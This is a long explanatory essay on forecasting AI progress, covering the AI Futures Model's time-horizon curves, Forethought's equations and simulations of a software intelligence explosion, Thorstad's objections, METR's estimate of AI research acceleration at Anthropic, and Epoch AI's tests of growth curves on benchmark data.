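The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, makes the horizon depend on effective compute rather than directly on the date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. The doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much more or less growth in effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs than the last. If the factor is 1, the horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute, and if it is below 1, the horizon reaches infinity at a finite level of effective compute.

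For example, suppose the next doubling requires three times as much effective compute and the factor is 0.9. The doubling after that requires 3^0.9, or 2.7 times as much, and the one after that 3^0.81, or 2.4 times. Multiplying all the steps gives 3^10, so the horizon becomes infinite once effective compute has grown about 59,000-fold. If effective compute grows exponentially, the horizon follows the same hyperbola in calendar time as in AI 2027. Slower investment or chip production delays the singularity, and AI that speeds up software research brings it forward.

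With median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model, with its superexponential option, had put it in January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to AI having less effect on research before it fully automates coding. Slower growth in computing and staff accounts for about one year, and the computing needed for experiments, which the old model ignored, accounts for about another. Revised parameters account for the remaining year, more than half of it because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old median settings implied.

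The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the forecast date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this sensitivity. Changing the growth factor alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative.

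A similar rule applies to the stage after coding. In AI 2027's model of the path to superintelligence, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.3 times as long as the first. The new model estimates this ratio from how quickly AI systems improve at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so there is no singularity. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as fast as AI 2027's model.

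### Forecasts against measured horizons

Under the superexponential option, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and falls by a tenth of a month every month. This prediction can be checked long before 2028.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. The 2024 figure is about six months, well above METR's first estimate of three and a half months for the period from 2024 onwards. Greenblatt had also thought that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but no jump of that size occurred.

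AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time in April 2026. METR had released a new version of its measure that showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on that trend.

| Date | Superexponential option (months) | Estimate from METR's data (months) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4.0 | 4.4 (Greenblatt, average for the year so far) |
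| April 2026 | 3.2 | 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) |

Horizons had therefore been growing much faster than the seven-month trend, at about the forecast's starting rate, but these estimates show little of the further shortening in doubling times that the curve requires. The AI 2027 version predicts even faster growth because it adds help from AI systems doing research. The estimates are uncertain by more than the gap between the columns, so the comparison doesn't rule out acceleration.

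Kokotajlo had considered the faster trend in the December post and leaned against reading it as the start of a hyperbola. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones whose scores had no reason to approach infinity, and companies had been expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, too rapidly to keep up the pace. He thought the trend was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. It had not slowed by April, when Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's change was unrelated to growth, since Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

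In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved most of the weight from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their reasons were that no one knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the horizon trend should be. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This version needs no singularity, and the group found that it gave much the same date as the time-horizon method.

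In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. The August update raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the story's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027.

The forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening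 before 2029. The new evidence concerns the feedback from AI to research, which AI 2027 modelled separately from the 10% rule, so it can shorten the forecast even if each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last.

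## Forethought's models of software that improves itself

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses mainly on the feedback from AI to AI research, which is one component of AI 2027. Its researchers ask whether AI systems that had taken over AI research could cause an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, on the chips they already had. They start from an equation that economists use for human research.

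### The research equation

Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where the constant δ sets the pace. The equation contains two drags on progress. The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated effort. People who work on the same problems at the same time repeat some of one another's work, so at λ = 0.6, doubling the staff raises output by only 52%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β), so at β = 0.25, a team of fixed size would see its growth rate fall by 16% with every doubling of A. Kremer's model of population and ideas has neither drag (λ = 1 and β = 0).

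Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If we measure A by how much research work a given set of chips can do, then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. With C fixed, substitution gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the feedback law dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ > β, because each doubling of software then adds more than enough labour to offset the added difficulty of the next. Because dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any acceleration is hyperbolic, not double-exponential.

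Forethought's papers also use the letter r, but for a different number, written here as ρ. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. When research effort grows exponentially, the growth rate of A can hold steady only if L^λ and A^β rise in step. A then grows as L^(λ/β), so ρ = λ/β. The exponent and the returns are linked by

r = 1 + λ(1 − 1/ρ).

The returns and the exponent are easy to confuse because they pass 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they can be far apart. With λ = 0.3, for example, returns of 3 give an exponent of only 1.2.

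Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the returns ρ are 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

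### Estimating the returns to research

ρ can be estimated before research is automated, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. The estimate compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Across many families of algorithms, for example, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating that figure with great caution, and rely more on Epoch AI's statistical estimates for particular fields.

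| Field | Estimated returns, ρ |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant field, runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also relies on a count of researchers, so a change in their average ability would distort it.

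These figures measure efficiency, meaning how much less computing is needed for the same performance. Eth and Davidson argue that new abilities matter more, and that techniques applied after training add further gains, so they raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, which would not be the case in an explosion of software alone.

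Davidson and Thomas Houlden narrow this down to a single median in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The table shows their steps.

| Adjustment | Returns after it |
|---|---|
| Starting figure, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training | 4 |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
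| No larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple the figure, and the other three more than undo that increase. Each adjustment is larger than the final figure's margin above 1, so whether progress accelerates depends on them. For instance, the doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6 and software progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this uncertainty and implies a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates.

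### What goes into the simulation

The simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation holds computing power constant from then on, an assumption Davidson and Houlden call conservative because companies would probably keep adding chips.

The first parameter is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once these systems start work. It is much smaller than 900 because researchers duplicate effort and need computing power for their experiments. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, which corresponds to an average of about 10 for software. When asked about each source of improvement separately, they gave higher figures, equivalent to 28 for software. The research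 equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They favored lower values because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

The second parameter is ρ, and the third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They start from the human brain, which takes an estimated 10^24 operations to learn what an adult knows. If training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations, it is ten thousand times less efficient than human learning, and they allow for a gap of between two and six powers of ten.

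The remaining gains would come from surpassing the brain's efficiency. A brain receives little data for its size, spends few of its waking hours on AI research, and has to learn with slow, local connections. Guesses at the gain from overcoming each shortcoming added up to between 4 and 14 powers of ten, but Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might have been counted twice. They describe this parameter as especially uncertain. The largest gain that Epoch AI had measured in language models was a hundredfold over three years, which gives some support to their caution about the upper end, but such a short record is weak evidence of what is ultimately possible.

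A fourth, less important parameter, p, says how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. It takes the place of λ because software research in this model needs computing as well as labour:

research input = L^α C^(1−α).

If α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, then p = αλ = 0.3. The range for p is 0.15 to 0.6. The exponent of the feedback law is now 1 + p(1 − 1/ρ), which is only 1.05 at the median settings, so each doubling of software initially takes 3.4% less time than the last. Mistaking Forethought's 1.2 for the exponent would give a reduction of 13%.

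### Probabilities from random draws

Davidson and Houlden used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs the model many times, each time drawing a random value for every parameter from its range. They drew three of the parameters uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32. They drew the distance to the limits uniformly from its range. They took the share of runs with a given outcome as its probability.

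| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden measure AI progress in years of progress at the recent pace. They assume that software supplied half of that progress and computing power the other half, so six years of the usual software progress alone count as three years of AI progress. They consider at most one significant figure of their results meaningful. They broadly conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

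A large part of the 57% has little to do with acceleration, because an initial speed-up of 8 would deliver four years' worth of progress in the first year even with no acceleration afterwards. Ten years' worth requires limits at least ten orders of magnitude away, and either returns that stay favourable for most of that distance or a very large initial speed-up.

Allowing for the time it takes to train each new system hardly changes the results, because developers in this variant of the model use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. (Ord's model, discussed later, treats this step more strictly.) In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. This variant starts from an earlier, less advanced point, so Davidson and Houlden gave it higher returns and more distant limits, which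 they say explain the increase.

### How the acceleration fades

If ρ stayed above 1 for ever, A would become infinite at a finite date. To prevent this, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from ρ at every doubling, so that ρ reaches zero when software reaches its limit. The whole model fits in a short loop, shown here with the median settings:

```
D = 3/8          # months for the first doubling
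returns = 1.2
p = 0.3
limit = 88       # doublings available before the limit
t = 0
for n in range(limit):
    t = t + D
    D = D * 2**(p*(1/returns - 1))
    returns = returns - 1.2/limit
```

Software had been doubling every three months and research is now eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes three eighths of a month. Software supplies half of all AI progress, so producing a year's worth of AI progress from software alone takes two years' worth of software doublings, or eight. A limit 11 years of AI progress away is therefore 88 doublings away.

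| Doublings so far | ρ | Time for the next doubling | Month reached | Month reached if ρ stayed at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 11 days | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 9 days | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 12 days | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 44 | 0.6 | 43 days | 19 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 113 days | 32 | 9.1 |

With ρ fixed at 1.2, the singularity comes after 11 months. If ρ falls instead, progress accelerates for less than five months and peaks at only a third above its starting pace. The first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of progress, the second 1.4 and the third 0.5, which is what software contributed each year before automation. Progress returns to that pace with more than 40% of the doublings still to come, because the remaining ones are so hard to achieve.

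Nobody knows how returns fall as software approaches its limits, and Davidson and Houlden accept that their straight-line decline could be badly wrong in either direction. This assumption greatly affects the results. If returns instead stayed at 1.2 until the last eight of the 88 doublings, ten years' worth of progress would take just over ten months, with the same median settings and the same limit. It would be very hard to tell in the early months which path software was on, because the two paths reach the fifteenth doubling within about a week of each other.

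### Adding chips to the loop

Software improvements too weak to cause an explosion by themselves could still contribute to a larger one, because better AI can also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Houlden to combine these feedback loops. In the combined model, an explosion occurs if the loops' returns add up to more than 1.

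The reason is easiest to see with two loops. Let AI labour be proportional to A × H, where H is the quality of chip technology. The growth rate of labour is then the sum of the growth rates of A and H. In steady growth, A grows ρ_A times as fast as labour and H grows ρ_H times as fast, so the growth rate of labour must equal (ρ_A + ρ_H) times itself. That is possible only if ρ_A + ρ_H is exactly 1. If the sum is larger, each round of improvement produces more than enough labour to sustain the pace, and growth accelerates. For example, if returns were 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chip technology, either loop would fizzle on its own, but the two together would lead to an explosion.

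The estimate of ρ for chip technology starts at about 5, the historical figure for all research inputs. Counting only human labour lowers it to 3. Roughly doubling that to account for the more capable AI that better chips allow, and reducing it because easy ideas have already been used up, gives about 4. When factories and machines build more factories and machines, doubling the inputs roughly doubles the output even without new ideas, so any improvement in the technology pushes ρ above 1.

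| Loops included | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

These probabilities are judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down. They are lower than returns of 4 might suggest because chips may be close to physical limits, and because the same mistake could affect every loop. For example, if extra intelligence were of little use in research, all the estimates of ρ would be too high. The rule for adding returns also shows only whether growth speeds up or slows down, not how fast it is. A loop that includes building factories could accelerate and still take years over each doubling.

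### Can thinking replace experiments?

The most serious objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Software improved quickly in years when computing power was also growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from researchers' work. If most of it came from the added computing power, a huge increase in AI labour on a fixed set of chips would achieve little.

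The simulation assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing computing power, so research input can grow without limit even on the same chips. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the research input, and ten thousand times as much gives a hundred times. If every experiment instead needs a fixed amount of labour and a fixed amount of computing, further labour adds nothing once the chips are fully occupied. Research input then stops growing, dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(1−β), and growth is slower than exponential however high the returns were in the past.

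Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, could be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the equation, the number of experiments would rise with A even if the number of chips stayed the same, which would restore the full feedback. This works only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments are as large as the most advanced systems of the day. If so, being able to run more small experiments helps much less.

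Davidson and Houlden conclude instead that past progress can't have depended on running more and more of those large experiments. The most advanced systems have grown along with the supply of computing, so companies have never been able to run many more experiments of that size than before. This weakens the objection, but smaller experiments did become more plentiful and may have driven the progress.

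AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment. They could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare it with every earlier one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing, which suggests that small runs can sometimes replace large ones. Work on prompts and on the software around a model needs little computing. Eth and Davidson still regard the objection as an open question and suggest studying it by checking whether past advances such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, depended on growth in hardware.

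### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against explosive growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took so many more researchers and so much more money that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

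Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the problems are difficult no matter who works on them. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

Forethought's equation already contains this decline, in the exponent β, so the two sides disagree about its size. The chip example favours Forethought. If productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace held steady, research effort must have risen eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had designed their successors with returns that high, they would have improved faster and faster.

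Past returns don't establish what later returns will be, and Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point. Early research on any technology tends to look favourable because the easy ideas are still available. Thorstad objects in particular to treating one moment of rapid progress as evidence for sustained acceleration. The simulation partly accounts for this. At its median settings, returns fall below 1 after 15 of the 88 doublings, and in about 40% of runs they are below 1 from the start. The simulated explosion lasts for months and then dies away, which is much less than the sustained growth Thorstad argues against.

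Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Experiments are the obvious candidate for the bottleneck in a software explosion.

Another argument concerns what A measures. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Changing the scale on which we measure capability can't remove a singularity, so slow gains in a chess rating are an objection not in themselves, but if research output follows the rating rather than the computing power. Forethought measures software by the number of extra AI researchers that would be equally useful. This leaves the empirical question of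 how many average researchers a slightly better one is worth. Forethought's answer is the factor of 2 in the estimate of ρ, and the evidence for it comes from within the range of human ability.

### The speed-up measured at Anthropic

METR has since published an estimate that can be compared with the assumed initial speed-up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. Its estimate is a doubled pace relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and applies to well-defined tasks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express'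 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Forethought's parameter refers to software alone, so the figures for the overall pace need converting. If software supplied half of earlier progress and the contribution of computing power hasn't changed, then when the overall pace doubles, software is improving three times as fast as before. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and counting only that share lowers the factor to about 2.6. METR's range for the overall pace corresponds to a factor between 1.5 and 4.2.

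Forethought's range for the speed-up from full automation starts at 2, and Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. That minimum now looks too low, unless METR's estimate is wrong or weaker systems already provide most of the available speed-up. If they do, software would also be nearer its limits when full automation arrived, and returns would be lower, so a larger speed-up today doesn't necessarily mean a larger explosion later.

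In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate, that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In the research equation, a twelvefold increase in labour speeds up software progress 2.1 times if it is like hiring more people (12^0.3), and 3.5 times if it is like having the same people think faster (12^0.5). The measured speed-up lies between the two, so the poll answers are compatible with the equation. The comparison is loose, because the poll concerned one recent model and the benchmark figure covers a whole year.

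The acceleration surprised people who had thought hard about the question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't easily see the acceleration because most of the evidence comes from unreleased models. METR warns that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

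None of these figures measures ρ. A pace that has doubled once could keep rising, hold steady or fall back, just as an initial speed-up of 8 in the simulation can come before either an explosion or a fizzle. Estimating ρ would require data on how the pace changes as software improves while computing power for experiments stays the same, but Anthropic's supply of chips has been growing throughout.

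METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing and data, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster.

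## Tests on AI data: Epoch's eight curves and OpenAI's pretraining loss

Anyone can test growth curves on published benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI capability by how well each predicts results left out of the fit. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text before any further training. Progress sped up around 2024 in Epoch AI's data and in 2026 in OpenAI's.

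### Four measures of capability

Epoch AI used four measures. One was METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI built the other two for the study. One draws on several mathematics benchmarks and the other on WeirdML V2, a set of problems in which a model has to write working machine-learning code.

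The mathematics index allows for some questions being harder than others. Each AI model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Epoch AI chose the values of θ, a and b that best reproduced the recorded answers. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of a correct answer, P/(1 − P), as e^(a(θ − b)). On a question with a = 1, each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The scale is logarithmic, so if ability rises linearly over time, the odds grow exponentially. Epoch AI then rescaled ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, which makes the scores comparable with ECI.

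Frequent releases can look like fast progress even when each one adds little. Epoch AI therefore prepared every data set in four ways. One version kept only the models that beat all earlier ones, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing straight lines between consecutive records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

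### Eight curves on a logarithmic scale

Epoch AI fitted its curves to y = ln H, the natural logarithm of the time horizon H. The slope of y is the growth rate of H, so each formula for y corresponds to a type of growth in H.

| Curve for y = ln H | Growth of the horizon H |
|---|---|
| Straight line, a + bt | Exponential |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
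| Line with at most one break, placed by the data | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| a + t(b + c ln t) | Rate rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic, a + bt + ct² | Exponential-plus |
| a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rate rises as a power of time; exponential-plus if p = 2 |
| Exponential, a + be^(ct) | Double-exponential |
| Hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

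Epoch AI's hyperbola, in the last row, is a hyperbola in ln H, whereas earlier models used an ordinary hyperbola in H. ln H rises as 1/(t₀ − t), and doubling times shrink as the square of the time remaining. The feedback law is dH/dt = H(ln H − a)²/b, in the same family as A(ln A)². Ord notes that growth of this kind outpaces every ordinary hyperbola but is less concentrated in the final moment. With an ordinary hyperbola, ln H rises only as the logarithm of 1/(t₀ − t), and doubling times shrink in proportion to the time remaining. The curve behind AI 2027, whose doubling times shrink by a fixed share, is an ordinary hyperbola in H, so Epoch AI did not test it on the time horizon.

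To compare the curves, suppose the horizon starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 1.4 a year, which doubles it about every six months. On the accelerating curves, that rate initially rises by 0.7 a year.

| Growth of H | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.01 | 4.1 | 16 | 67 |
| Exponential-plus | 2.20 | 5.8 | 67 | about 1,560 |
| Double-exponential | 2.22 | 6.1 | 123 | about 17,000 |
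| Epoch AI's hyperbola | 2.23 | 6.5 | 270 | about 20 million |
| Ordinary hyperbola | 2.24 | 7.0 | infinite | none |

Epoch AI's hyperbola is steeper than an ordinary one when both have the same singularity date and that date is close. Here both start with the same rate and acceleration, so the ordinary hyperbola reaches infinity after two years and Epoch AI's after four.

### Predicting six months ahead

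A curve with more adjustable constants tends to fit past data more closely, as Hanson's three growth modes did. To avoid rewarding this flexibility, Epoch AI scored the curves on their predictions instead of their fits, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, it fitted all eight curves to results up to January 2024 and measured their errors on later AI models. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out. The initial cutoff dates for the other measures were between June 2024 and January 2025.

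Epoch AI measured each curve's errors in predicting the next result alone and all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance because that was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough for the limited span of the data. To test the ranking's stability, it dropped each observation in turn (or a tenth of the days, in the daily versions) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers.

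There was strong evidence that progress on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up since 2023. Across these three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to other models. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Their time horizon therefore doubled in about a half to a third of the time.

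Several accelerating curves came close to the winner on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The worked example suggests one reason. After six months, all four accelerating curves are about 10% above the exponential, but the highest is less than 2% above the lowest. It is therefore much easier to detect acceleration in a six-month test than to identify its type, which determines whether a singularity follows.

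The winning curve also relied on hindsight. The test on ECI begins in June 2024, and a forecaster at that time could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models because OpenAI released its first, o1, later that year. Separate lines describe growth after a change but don't predict when a change will come. Nagy and colleagues had raised the same problem with their joined exponentials for computing hardware, since a curve that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another.

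A single straight line, by contrast, best predicted WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The test may also have missed a real change, since the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

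### Jumps, changes of pace and steady acceleration

A one-off improvement can look like a growth rate that keeps rising. Suppose a time horizon doubles twice in one year and four times in the next. It may have kept its old pace apart from a single jump of two doublings just after month 12, switched to a faster, steady pace at month 12, or followed an exponential-plus curve throughout. The table gives the total number of doublings in each case.

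| Process | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Single change of pace | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Exponential-plus | 0.75 | 2 | 3.75 | 6 | 12 |

Results from months 0, 12 and 24 alone could not distinguish the jump, the change of pace and steady acceleration. If the horizon started at one minute, it would reach 64 minutes after two years in all three cases. A year later it would be about 4 hours with the jump, 17 with the change of pace and 68 with steady acceleration. More frequent results would soon reveal the jump. The change of pace is harder to distinguish from steady acceleration, because the two never differ by more than a quarter of a doubling in the first two years.

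The real measurements are much less precise than that. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set a firm upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

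A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests how a temporary speed-up could arise. Developers had been expanding reinforcement learning until it used nearly as much computing as pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Once reinforcement learning catches up, its computing use can no longer grow faster than the total. If the extra growth stopped soon, the commenter estimates, it would permanently bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. In April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project still put the doubling time at about four months, so the old trend had not visibly returned.

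Combining companies into one frontier can also make separate, one-time speedups look like continuous acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), noticed this after METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. OpenAI's progress on ECI had doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's had not changed. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. Because these were single speedups at different companies, they did not make the frontier four times as fast.

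For example, suppose company X gains 1 point in the first year and 2 points a year after that, while company Y gains 1.25 points a year for two years and 2.5 points a year after that. Both start at zero. The best score available then rises by 1.25 points a year at first, by 2 once X overtakes Y, and by 2.5 once Y regains the lead. A curve fitted to the frontier would bend upwards twice, although each company sped up only once.

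nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's change was simply the benefit of reinforcement learning arriving later than at OpenAI, and not AI speeding up research. The timing alone can't settle this, because either cause could produce the same change of slope. It does undermine any argument that treats the two breaks as successive turns of one feedback loop. On the separate question of a jump, thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models could fit a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the results from unreleased models rule this out.

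### OpenAI's loss record

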